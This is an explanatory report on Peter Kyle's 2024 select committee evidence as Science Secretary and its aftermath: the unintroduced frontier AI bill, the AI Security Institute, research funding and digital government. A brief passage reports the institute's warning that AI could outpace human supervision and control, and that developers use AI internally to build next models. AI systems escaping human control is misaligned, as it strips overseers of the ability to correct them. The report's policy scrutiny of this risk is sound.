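# Peter Kyle's evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee: the December 2024 hearing and the letters of 2025

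## The hearing, its date and its published record

Peter Kyle, a Labour politician, ran the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from July 2024 to September 2025. On 3 December 2024, he answered questions about the department's work from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs chaired by Chi Onwurah. The subjects ranged from research grants to digital identity, and near the end Kyle promised a law on the most capable AI models. His answers, the seven corrections he later made to them and the letters he sent the committee in 2025 are the main record of what he committed to do as Science Secretary.

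Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created DSIT in February 2023 from parts of the business and culture ministries. The department paid for most publicly funded research, largely through the grant-giving body UK Research and Innovation, and was responsible for AI policy, telecoms and online safety. After the July 2024 election, the new Labour government added digital teams from elsewhere in Whitehall, including the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's websites and online services. Much of the hearing concerned this change. Kyle told the committee that DSIT had previously been "broadly a funding body" and had never had to think about citizens.

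### What a committee can ask of a minister

Select committees check the work of government departments. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) describes a typical inquiry, in which a committee picks a topic, invites written submissions, questions witnesses and publishes a report with recommendations. The government should reply within two months, but the committee cannot require anyone to act on its recommendations.

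The committee has even less power over ministers. Commons departmental committees can "send for persons, papers and records", which lets them summon most people in the UK. Hannah White explains in *In contempt?*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, a think tank, that this power does not extend to ministers, who represent the Crown, or to members of either House. Kyle was both a minister and an MP, so the committee could only invite him. White was writing when Mike Ashley, founder of the retailer Sports Direct, was refusing a summons from the business committee. Even against private citizens, the sanctions are largely theoretical, since the Commons last fined anyone for contempt in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880. Ministers attend because convention expects it and staying away would be embarrassing. Kyle had himself sat on the business committee between 2016 and 2020.

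The second witness, Sarah Munby, was DSIT's permanent secretary, the civil servant who ran the department and accounted for its money. Under the government's guidance, the *Osmotherly Rules* (2014), a committee can formally order a named official to attend, but the official still answers under the minister's instructions.

The committee described the hearing as a "non-inquiry session", part of its regular scrutiny of DSIT. Such a session has no single topic and need not end in a report. Without a report, there are no recommendations that the government must answer within two months, so the committee had to rely on the transcript, follow-up letters and the prospect of another invitation to hold Kyle to his words.

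### The date

The hearing took place on Tuesday 3 December 2024, from 2.30pm to 4.30pm, in Room 6 of the Palace of Westminster. The transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), has the reference HC 504 and the hearing date on its front. The corrected text came out seven weeks later, on 21 January 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2025), the official entry for the document. Kyle dated his follow-up letter 14 December 2024, and the committee published it on 10 February 2025. These publication dates explain why writers often date the evidence to 2025.

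Three other hearings add to the confusion. On 5 November 2024, Kyle appeared before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, a different body with a similar name (*Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). On 11 November 2025, by then Business Secretary, he gave evidence to the Commons Business and Trade Committee (Beyond The Vote, *The work of the Department for Business and Trade*, 2025). On 3 December 2025, a year to the day after its hearing with Kyle, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned his successor, Liz Kendall (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025). Kyle gave that committee no oral evidence in 2025.

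### How the two hours went

Ten MPs attended, and nine asked questions. The transcript has 47 numbered questions, though in Q6 the Chair only hands over to a colleague. A vote in the House interrupted the session early on.

| Questions | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Q1–Q5 | Kyle's aims, his first months in office, the transfer of staff into DSIT, the coming spending review |
| Q6–Q22 | Economic growth, private investment, research budgets, ten-year funding, science spending by other departments |
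| Q23–Q29 | Skills, start-ups, visas for scientists, research outside the south-east |
| Q30–Q43 | The digital centre of government, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, NHS data, digital identity, the civil service workforce |
| Q44–Q46 | The AI bill, the AI Safety Institute, regulators, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research |
| Q47 | Social media algorithms and disinformation |

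The law and safety of AI came up in two questions, Q44 and Q45, both from Allison Gardner. Kyle set out the planned law in a single answer, and members had little time to test it. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's notice of the session, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), had listed eight likely topics, including cyber security, space strategy, and scientific and digital infrastructure. With five minutes left, the Chair still hoped to cover online safety, space, life sciences and infrastructure. Josh Simons asked the one remaining question, on algorithms, and the Chair closed by acknowledging that the committee had more to ask about space, life sciences, cyber security and infrastructure. Nobody raised copyright, which the committee and Kyle exchanged letters about in the first half of 2025.

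The tone was warm. Onwurah declared at Q2 that she and Kyle had worked together in opposition on some of the policies now under discussion, and George Freeman, a science minister in the previous government, welcomed the continuity. Kit Malthouse, another former minister, pressed Kyle hardest. Over five questions he asked how much of an 8.5% rise in the research budget would go back to the Treasury through higher national insurance, the payroll tax. Kyle said DSIT had not yet allocated the increase, and Malthouse did not get a figure.

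### What Kyle asked to be judged on

Asked at the start for his ambitions, Kyle said DSIT should contribute to economic growth, take a "much more assertive role" in moving government over to digital technology within and between departments, and change the relationship between individual citizens and the state.

Onwurah then asked, at Q3, what the committee should hold Kyle to account for delivering if he came back in six months. He again named three things, which closely followed his aims. He wanted the committee to judge whether research and science were focused on national priorities, and to look "very closely" at how departments, working with DSIT, began their digital transformation. The third was what he called citizen empowerment, meaning the use of data and digital services to give people more direct control over their dealings with the state. On this, he hoped members would "recognise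 changes and steps in those directions in the coming months."

Kyle gave no number, deadline or named product in this answer, although the question was about delivery. A minister can show focus, and steps in a direction, at almost any level of achievement. Kyle also did not mention the AI bill or online safety, on which he made or repeated firmer promises later that afternoon. Anyone checking his record therefore needs the undertakings he gave after Q3.

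He came closer to a method at Q30, when Simons asked how the public could measure the success of the digital centre. Kyle said he was building a dashboard to follow his priority programmes and would try to find a way to update the committee more regularly. Lauren Sullivan objected that the dashboards she had seen in local government "showed everything as absolutely rosy". Kyle replied that he wanted detailed information to find areas of underperformance, and that he would not be doing all of this in public. There is a fair case for that, since officials report problems more freely in private, but it left the committee dependent on what he chose to pass on.

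### The seven corrections

Witnesses before a select committee can ask for changes to the record after giving evidence. The published transcript keeps their spoken words in the body of the text and adds each change in a numbered footnote, marked as a correction or clarification "requested by witness". Kyle's evidence has two corrections and five clarifications.

| Question | What Kyle said | What the footnote substitutes or adds |
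|---|---|---|
| Q11 | "Over half" of the money pledged at the government's investment summit was for AI and life sciences | "A significant amount" of it was |
| Q20 | DSIT would maintain support for the International Science Partnerships Fund | It is maintaining support "into 2025/26" |
| Q37 | People had downloaded the app for One Login, the government's sign-in service, 7 million times | 8.8 million downloads |
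| Q37 | The market for private digital identity services could reach £800 million | The bill's digital identity measures would bring economic benefits of around £700 million a year |
| Q44 | A "voluntary code" governed frontier AI | "The voluntary commitments agreed at the AI Safety Summits" |
| Q45 | The government had tasked every regulator with assessing the effect of AI on its sector | Existing regulators are in most cases best placed to apply rules to AI, and DSIT is working with them on expertise and resources |
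| Q47 | The previous government published one algorithmic transparency report | It published "very few" such records |

Some of these notes are minor, but others change what Kyle can be held to. The note on Q20 limits an open-ended assurance to one further financial year. The two sums at Q37 measure different things, the size of a market and a yearly benefit to the economy, so it would be wrong to report the change as a cut of £100 million. The note on Q45 omits the claim that every regulator had an assessment to do and describes support for regulators in general terms.

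The footnote on Q44 is easy to miss and has the widest effect. Kyle used the phrase "voluntary code" five times in that answer, but the footnote is attached to only one of them. Anyone who quotes any of the other four without the footnote will describe a code that Kyle, on reflection, called something else. He had promised to put that code into law, so the substitution changes what he promised as well as the wording.

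### The follow-up letter and the letters of 2025

By the end of the session, members had asked for several things in writing or at a later date. Malthouse wanted a note of the projects behind the £24.3 billion of AI investment announced at the summit so that the committee could track them. He said that as a former minister he had seen many such announcements never quite come about. Onwurah asked when DSIT would report on science spending across all departments, about £7 billion of which lay outside its own budget, and Kyle replied, "In due course." Onwurah also hoped to hear back on progress with skills. On AI in healthcare, Gardner asked who is in charge when one regulator has approved a product and another takes over monitoring its use, and the Chair suggested that Kyle write to the committee about it.

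Those were the open requests when Kyle wrote eleven days later. His letter is published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), with the description "a follow up on the work of the department oral evidence session". Onwurah also took the request on science spending to the Treasury, which Kyle had told the committee held the detailed figures. The committee's *Correspondence* list shows that she wrote to the Chief Secretary to the Treasury on 3 January 2025, received a reply dated 20 January and wrote again on 29 January, repeating the request.

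The same list includes more than twenty letters from Kyle dated between January and August 2025, a few signed jointly with other ministers. They cover research allocations, the renaming of the AI Safety Institute, the GOV.UK app, copyright and many other subjects. There was no second hearing, so he continued his account of the department in these letters.

### After Kyle

Kyle left DSIT on 5 September 2025 to become Business Secretary, and Kendall took over. Emran Mian had also replaced Munby as permanent secretary. At the hearing in December 2025, Onwurah asked Kendall where her priorities diverged from Kyle's. "They are completely in alignment," Kendall said, adding that she wanted to see more women in science and technology. Her answer is evidence that Kyle's broad aims outlasted his time in the post, but it does not show what happened to any particular promise.

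Kendall and Mian appeared again on 8 July 2026. A week later Onwurah sent them a list of further questions, which Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State for Science and Technology* (2026) summarises. On 20 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and dismissed Kyle from the government. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. Responsibility for AI moved to the centre of government, in and around the Cabinet Office, an arrangement that the Institute for Government described as mostly a return to the position before DSIT existed.

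Tevye Markson (2026) reported in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* that Onwurah wrote to the three secretaries of state who had inherited DSIT's work, asking which teams would go where and whether online safety would still have a dedicated minister. She had also received assurances that her committee would continue.

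## The promised AI law and the AI Security Institute

The AI bill that Kyle described at Q44 had two parts. The first would require AI companies by law to keep promises they had already made. The second would turn the AI Safety Institute, the team inside DSIT that tested new models, into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Both parts concerned frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time. Kyle wanted existing regulators to handle AI in ordinary use.

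### Kyle's case for a narrow bill

Kyle argued for the first part by pointing to the power of the technology. According to the committee's transcript, he said frontier AI could do great good but also posed "some quite specific challenges", and that nobody could go on television and justify leaving it to a voluntary code among the companies. He also reassured the industry that he would not change the level of regulation and was "merely" giving existing arrangements a legal basis.

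It is hard to do both. A statute would have made it harder for a company to drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead. But a legal duty needs someone to judge whether a company has met it and some penalty if it has not, and each of these raises the level of regulation. Kyle did not say who would judge or what the penalty would be, and no member asked him.

Kyle's argument for the second part was political. He wanted the industry and the country to see that Britain had an institute that would stay out of "the rough and tumble of politics" and that no minister, "including me", could interfere with. Parliament would set its long-term objectives in statute. Kyle praised Rishi Sunak for founding the institute and said its research was keeping up with that of the leading AI companies. He wanted it to work alongside them so that models from America and the UK, developed "under liberal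 democracies", would arrive first, with safety built in. The role he described was that of a technical partner, and he mentioned no power to demand access to a model or to block its release.

At Q45 he explained why he did not want one law for every use of AI. He expected the technology to reach every office, help radiographers get sharper scans, and change how households use energy and how the National Grid runs. He feared that a law that tried to "name every possible use of it" would get bogged down and over-regulate. He preferred to watch how regulation developed and to update regulators' powers over time. The plan is weakest at the border between frontier AI and other AI, because a frontier model is a general-purpose technology. The model that the institute tests one month may be used to summarise patients' notes the next. Kyle's approach therefore depended on the institute handing over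 smoothly to the regulators.

### What correction 5 changes

Correction 5 replaced Kyle's phrase "voluntary code" with a reference to the commitments made at the AI safety summits. "Code" suggests a single text that Parliament could copy into an Act. The summit commitments were looser, and different companies had signed up to different things.

At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and leading AI companies agreed that both had a role in testing new models before and after release. The most detailed promises came from the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its models and to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a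 model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies promised to be open about how they were doing this, except where information was dangerous or commercially sensitive.

Each company drew up its own thresholds, which is the main difficulty in turning the commitments into law. Parliament could have required every developer to publish a framework and follow it. That would have stayed closest to Kyle's assurance about the regulatory level, but companies with weak thresholds would have had weak duties, and every company would have had a reason to write a loose framework. Common thresholds, set in the Act or by a regulator, would have solved this but made the rules stricter for some companies. The drafters would also have had to define a frontier model and decide whether the law applied to companies that had not signed the commitments.

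In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which examines the enlarged business department, listed ten gaps that the commitments left in the UK's framework for AI safety. The gaps include the lack of any statutory power to get access to models, independent check on companies' safety claims, mandatory reporting of incidents or power to stop a release. The committee also pointed out that firms based in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A UK law could still have imposed duties on companies offering models in Britain, though some might then have released their products elsewhere first. The bill Kyle outlined would have closed few of these gaps, because he had ruled out asking companies for more than they had already promised.

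### Testing before release, regulators afterwards

In her second question (Q45), Gardner worried that the government was paying too little attention to AI products once people were using them. She asked how the institute, the research agency ARIA and the Regulatory Innovation Office (a new unit for speeding up the regulation of new technologies) would work together. Kyle answered that they would not. He said the institute needed independence to concentrate "entirely" on safety before release, and that after release every regulator was responsible for the effects of AI in its own sector.

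Kyle said that testing by the institute, the first half of this arrangement, made sure that "all the issues you can imagine are taken care of before deployment". The institute was much less confident two years later. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) published a transcript in which the prime minister reads MPs a letter from the institute. Its staff stressed their uncertainty, but believed that if development continued as it was, AI could outpace people's ability to supervise and control it. They also reported that companies were using AI to build their next models. This work happens inside companies before release, so sector regulators do not see it, and a test of the finished product may come too late. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of controls on this internal use among its ten gaps.

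Gardner objected to the second half. She said that as the use of AI grows, the harm can grow too, and problems can fall between regulators. She gave an example from healthcare, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the development of a medical product and the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and care services, takes over when staff start to use it. AI products can change after approval, and Gardner asked who is then in charge of what. She had also complained that much of the liability falls on healthcare providers. Kyle did not reply to the example at the hearing, and Gardner moved on.

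Kyle had already given a broader assurance that every regulator was assessing the effect of non-frontier AI on its sector, with money from DSIT where needed. Correction 6 reduced this to general support for existing regulators. The committee could have asked to see the assessments he first described, but the corrected version gave it nothing so specific to request. Neither version answers Gardner's point, because two well-funded regulators can each assume that the other is monitoring a problem.

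Later evidence supports Gardner. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by MPs and peers, calls the law on AI "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body co-ordinates them, so people can be harmed and have no redress. The joint committee also extends Gardner's complaint about healthcare providers to the whole economy. It found that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot the risks.

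### ARIA and risk

At Q46 Gardner asked whether Kyle agreed with his science minister, Patrick Vallance, that the committee should leave ARIA alone. Kyle agreed with the general point, because ARIA exists to make high-risk investments, and politicians and officials are rarely comfortable with risk. As an example, he said that when DSIT tried out a GOV.UK chatbot with businesses, the first advice he received was to keep as far away from it as possible. He launched it himself, on film, to show civil servants that he would answer for it, although he said "it did speak French at one point". "I want to own the risk," he told the committee. Onwurah said members would be very keen to scrutinise the consequences.

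ARIA already had a statute, which makes it a useful comparison for the AI institute. At the December 2025 hearing, Kit Malthouse asked whether ARIA could simply send DSIT a note requesting £100 million. Emran Mian told the committee that ARIA's Act of Parliament gave it a high level of independence. It had £1.2 billion for four years and could move money between years. DSIT did not second-guess its investments, though ARIA had to account for what it achieved. Kyle had promised the AI institute similar independence from ministers.

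### The institute's new name

On 14 February 2025, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Onwurah of 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. He said that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. The institute would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office.

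As well as the risks from human criminals, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger could come from the models themselves. In a letter of 29 January, Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that the institute had hosted the secretariat for the report, which drew on 100 experts.

Kyle wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that other DSIT programmes would deal with bias. This was the most disputed part of the change. Critics, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected to the removal of bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. A small testing body may well do better work with a narrow remit, but this one excluded real harms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that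 flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

Kyle did not mention the bill or arm's-length status in the letter of 24 February. He made the change using the control over the institute that he had said he wanted to give up. He renamed the institute, narrowed its focus, "instructed" it on which models to test and set up a new team inside it, all without going to Parliament. Ministers also steer arm's-length bodies, so a statute would not have ruled out every step. But if Parliament had set the institute's objectives in law, a minister would have had to ask Parliament before changing them.

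### What happened to the bill

Kyle left DSIT in September 2025 without introducing the bill, and no government AI bill followed. On 3 December 2025, at Q81, Onwurah asked Liz Kendall for a yes or no on whether a bill would come before the government's plans for AI assurance, which means checking AI systems on behalf of the companies that use them. Kendall said she was thinking about specific areas where the government might need to act "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill", and Onwurah replied that this sounded like a no.

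Kendall's rejection of an all-encompassing bill was odd, because Kyle had never proposed one and had argued against one before the same committee. She did not say what had happened to the narrow bill he had proposed. Time was short, and the Chair moved on to AI sovereignty, although she asked at the end for a letter covering the future legislative programme.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Kendall again on 8 July 2026. Members put 105 numbered questions to her and Mian, and none was about an AI bill or the institute. Kendall came closest at Q39, when Emily Darlington asked how legislation could keep up with technology. Kendall called the process "unbelievably and probably unacceptably slow", noting that the Online Safety Act had taken eight years and was still not fully in force. She worried that if Parliament legislated on specifics, technology would find a way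 round them. Her answer gives a reason to start early on a law for frontier AI, but also to doubt that a detailed one would last.

When DSIT closed later that month, the institute appears to have moved with AI policy to the centre of government. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that Ollie Ilott would run a new AI Taskforce in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced Leung's joint appointment as the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. In October, the institute's website still described it as a directorate of DSIT, which would make it part of the department, with no separate legal existence.

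The institute also had no legal basis for its work by November 2026, so neither part of Kyle's promise had been kept. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI and that the institute, which it praised highly, was not a regulator. The institute relied on voluntary co-operation, which did not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents or action when the institute and a company disagreed about safety.

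### The government's position in late 2026

Pressure for a law grew in the autumn of 2026, although its supporters wanted different things. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation, with duties proportionate to each system's risk. This was much broader than Kyle's bill and close to the kind of law he had warned against. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had made a similar case in June (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Andy Burnham to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control. The government said this was not the right approach.

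Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government's general policy had not changed since correction 6. On 28 September, the Foreign Office restated in a written answer in the Lords that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Goldsmith and Wood, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

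Narayan was blunter at the Labour conference. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material generally risks a civil claim. Narayan's argument also does not address the purpose of Kyle's bill. British users depend largely on models built abroad, and limits on building models in Britain do not make those models safer.

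A better reason for caution is that the institute depends on the companies. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese development of AI agents while having to act carefully as calls for regulation grow. Companies that co-operate voluntarily might share less with a body that could penalise them. But they can also withdraw their co-operation at any time, and the institute could not then insist on seeing a model.

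On 30 November Burnham set out the government's plan to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons select committees. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains that he wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its four principles are that humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors. Burnham told Byrne that the experts might work inside the AI companies. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to companies and other countries.

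Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about a dedicated AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come first. He accepted that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, did not fully cover the problems AI raises. Ten days earlier, the government had stressed the role of existing specialist regulators in its reply to the human rights committee.

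There is a sound argument for this order, since most frontier developers are outside Britain and an agreement that included the United States and China would reach them far better than a British statute. But an agreement on principles would not give the institute a right to see a model. For the time being, Burnham was asking companies to be transparent and responsible, which they had already promised at Seoul. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had recommended both international co-operation and domestic legislation, warning that either alone would have limits. Burnham conceded that the pace of development might force governments to act before the G20 summit in November 2027. Two years after Kyle told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that "the time has come" for a British bill, Business Quarter found no timetable for one.

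## The AI action plan, research money and digital government

The AI bill never appeared, but Kyle published his plan for AI growth less than six weeks after the hearing. He had commissioned it from Matt Clifford, a technology investor, in his first week as Science Secretary, along with two reviews of how well the state used digital technology. The plan, digital government and research funding took up most of the two-hour hearing, and four of Kyle's seven corrections concern what he said about them.

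### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

At Q43 of the transcript, Gardner asked how the AI plan differed from the reviews, because she thought she had heard Kyle call it a reform plan. He replied that the two reviews were about reforming the state. One assessed the digital skills and capacity of every department, and the other looked at the structure of DSIT's new digital centre. Clifford's AI plan, he said, was about "society more broadly" and the country's capacity to exploit AI. Kyle had already told George Freeman that businesses, particularly smaller ones, were taking up digital technology far more slowly than in America. He said government could not make the change for them, but could not stand back either.

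The AI Opportunities Action Plan came out on 13 January 2025 with 50 recommendations, and the government said it would take all of them forward. The most ambitious was to expand the public computing capacity available to AI researchers at least twentyfold by 2030. Clifford also proposed AI growth zones, where data centres would get faster planning decisions and power connections, and a new unit to back British AI companies. He wanted the government to open at least five valuable public datasets to researchers.

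Progress on computing is hard to measure. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025, but Rishi Sunak's government had funded it two years earlier. In her two hearings, Liz Kendall gave the committee no figure for progress towards the twentyfold increase.

Kendall told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2025 that the government had announced four growth zones in 11 months. By July 2026 she was describing zones in Lanarkshire, north Wales, south Wales and the north-east of England, many of them on former industrial land. Each would get £5 million to train local workers. Onwurah pointed out that data centres directly create few permanent jobs, and that some outside the zones had not received the investment companies had promised or had struggled to connect to the grid. Asked whether the promised money would arrive, Kendall told the committee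 she was confident it would. She then talked about skills and local taskforces, which do not solve the problem of connecting to the grid.

The unit for British companies became the Sovereign AI Unit, with £500 million and the venture capitalist James Wise as chair. DSIT also promised £100 million to buy AI chips from British firms that managed to develop them, and by July 2026 Kendall had a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. She argued that Britain would be "in hock to the US" without enough data centres of its own. She did not tell the committee how much of the £500 million the unit had invested, or in which companies.

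### The investment summit and correction 1

The sovereign fund is small compared with the private investment Kyle described at Q11. He said companies had committed £63 billion at the government's investment summit in October 2024. He called £24.3 billion of that, about 39%, "directly AI-related", and said over half of the total was for AI and life sciences together.

For that to be true, the two sectors had to total more than £31.5 billion, with life sciences adding at least £7.2 billion to the AI money. Correction 1 weakened the claim to "a significant amount". Kyle did not change the £24.3 billion, so the 39% stands, but the corrected sentence gives no share for life sciences, so it cannot be checked.

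A bigger problem with all such totals is that a pledge may never turn into spending, and a company may announce at a summit what it was going to build anyway. Kit Malthouse raised the first point with Kyle. He raised the second with Kendall in July 2026, when she and Emran Mian credited a drug-pricing deal with the United States for a £300 million investment by AstraZeneca. Malthouse said the company would have invested regardless, and Mian replied that AstraZeneca had said it would not. Neither witness named a second example when asked, although Kendall had written to the committee days earlier that the deal had already secured over £1 billion, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Secretary of State* (2026).

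Freeman asked Kyle and Sarah Munby for figures on private research investment by sector, to compare with public funding. Munby said DSIT was working on them with the Office for National Statistics but did not have them yet. Freeman asked again a year later, and Kendall called it "a point very well made".

### How much of the research increase was new money

Kyle was proud of the 8.5% rise in the research budget, because the press had predicted cuts. When Malthouse asked how much of it would go on higher national insurance, he gave the example of the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical laboratory in London. It employed 1,500 people on a budget of about £200 million, and he guessed that the tax rise would cost it more than £2 million. An 8.5% rise in the Crick's whole budget, which Kyle did not promise, would have been worth £17 million, and the tax rise would have taken about 12% of that.

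Kyle's reason for not giving a figure was weak. He said DSIT had not yet allocated the increase, but the extra tax on existing staff depends on their pay, so DSIT could have estimated it before deciding where any new money would go. Malthouse made much the same point about existing programmes.

The spending review of June 2025 set research budgets for four years. The government called its £86 billion the largest research settlement ever. Mian gave the breakdown in December 2025:

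| Research budget | £ billion over four years |
|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | 38.6 |
| EU programmes such as Horizon | 8.7 |
| UK Space Agency | 2.8 |
| Met Office | 1.5 |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 1.2 |
| Rest of DSIT's share | 5.7 |
| Other departments | 27.5 |

The total averages £21.5 billion a year, about 5% more before inflation than the £20.4 billion science budget Onwurah cited at Kyle's hearing. The commitment is real, and four years of certainty is useful in itself, but "largest ever" exaggerates the increase.

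Correction 2 limited Kyle's assurance on the International Science Partnerships Fund to 2025/26, again because DSIT could not plan further ahead. Emily Darlington had asked about research paid for from the aid budget. Munby told her at the hearing that DSIT would revisit its priorities in the next spending review, so the narrower wording was probably accurate even then.

### Priorities and physics

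Kyle asked the committee to judge him on whether research served national priorities. He accepted that setting priorities means some fields lose out, and promised to be "very up front and honest" about which ones.

His successor had to deal with this in physics. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), the part of UKRI that pays for particle physics, astronomy and large laboratories, had a flat budget while its costs rose. Kendall blamed the increase on energy prices, exchange rates and subscriptions to international projects. According to Beyond the Vote, UKRI buys protection against currency movements for about 90% of its expected subscription payments, so exchange rates should explain only part of the increase. Daniel Zeichner cited research in which 74% of 457 early-career researchers in these fields said they were actively considering a job abroad.

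Patrick Vallance, the science minister, had told the committee there would be no cuts to physics. Kendall defended this by saying that the STFC's overall budget was not falling. That is true in cash terms, but a laboratory with a flat budget and a larger electricity bill has to cut something. When Darlington asked if she would overrule decisions that put British physics at risk, Kendall would not answer a hypothetical question. Onwurah said the committee was "very confused" about who was responsible. Kyle had promised openness, but Onwurah complained that the minutes of an STFC council meeting had changed in substance afterwards, in their account of a shift away from curiosity-driven research. Kendall accepted that the matter "could have been handled better".

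### Ten-year funding

Kyle offered ten-year research budgets only "in certain circumstances", where stability would bring in private investment, though some members understood him to have promised more. Darlington, for example, welcomed "the 10-year R&D settlement". Kyle said researchers on three-year grants spend the first year getting started and the end worrying about what comes next. He cited an area of aerospace where funding of up to ten years had attracted almost twice as much private investment as in other sectors. He did not name the programme, and aerospace differs from other sectors in more ways than grant length.

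A year later there were two such settlements, for the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge and the National Quantum Computing Centre. Mian listed four reasons for granting one: to sustain infrastructure for discovery, to form long partnerships with industry, to build up skilled staff, or to work with international partners. He had no target number, and warned that if DSIT committed too much money for a decade, there might be none left for a brilliant team that emerged in year four. He admitted that DSIT did not yet have clear criteria for success.

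Adam Thompson, a former scientist, was more interested in what this meant for researchers. He had worked on contracts of six months or a year, which made it almost impossible to get a mortgage. An institute with a long budget can still offer short contracts. Asked in 2024 whether early-career researchers would get more security, Kyle said, "I hope so." Kendall said the same in 2025.

### The digital centre of government

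DSIT's *GDS response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Call for Evidence* states that the digital centre combined three teams from the Cabinet Office: the Government Digital Service (GDS), the Central Digital and Data Office, and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for civil servants. The merged body kept the GDS name.

Kyle told the committee that he had separated running these services from governing them. Pat McFadden for the Cabinet Office, Darren Jones for the Treasury and Kyle himself oversaw the centre. The arrangement made sense because DSIT was a young department with little power over larger ones. The Institute for Government later wrote that DSIT had struggled at first to influence the rest of government. The drawback was that Kyle helped supervise a service he also ran.

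From July 2024 departments also had to refer any non-critical digital project to the ministers before spending more than £1 million on it, and the ministers checked whether it met the government's standards and priorities. Kyle did not say how many projects they had turned down. A check on large new projects leaves out smaller purchases and existing contracts, and the committee later found that the government still lacked adequate data on what it spent.

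At Q42, Onwurah pointed out that the advisory board on digital public services, led by Martha Lane Fox, had no trade union member, although civil servants would have to use whatever the centre built. Kyle said "It might be a gap" and offered to look at it. He also called old computer systems a national security problem and spoke frankly about long contracts that lock departments' data into one supplier's products.

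DSIT responded to the supplier problem by bargaining harder. Mian said a new government-wide deal had cut the price of Microsoft products, and that DSIT had reached a similar agreement with Google. DSIT was also inviting small firms to build prototypes of planning software for councils. Cheaper deals save money but also give departments a reason to stay with the same companies. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large suppliers.

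### The blueprint and the £45 billion

Kyle had promised the committee that the two reviews would be ready around the new year, and he presented both to Parliament on 21 January 2025 (Kyle, 2025). DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025) put public spending on digital technology at over £26 billion a year and the digital workforce at nearly 100,000. The accompanying blueprint contained a six-point plan, ranging from joining up services to greater transparency, and an estimate that digitisation could bring £45 billion a year in savings and productivity gains.

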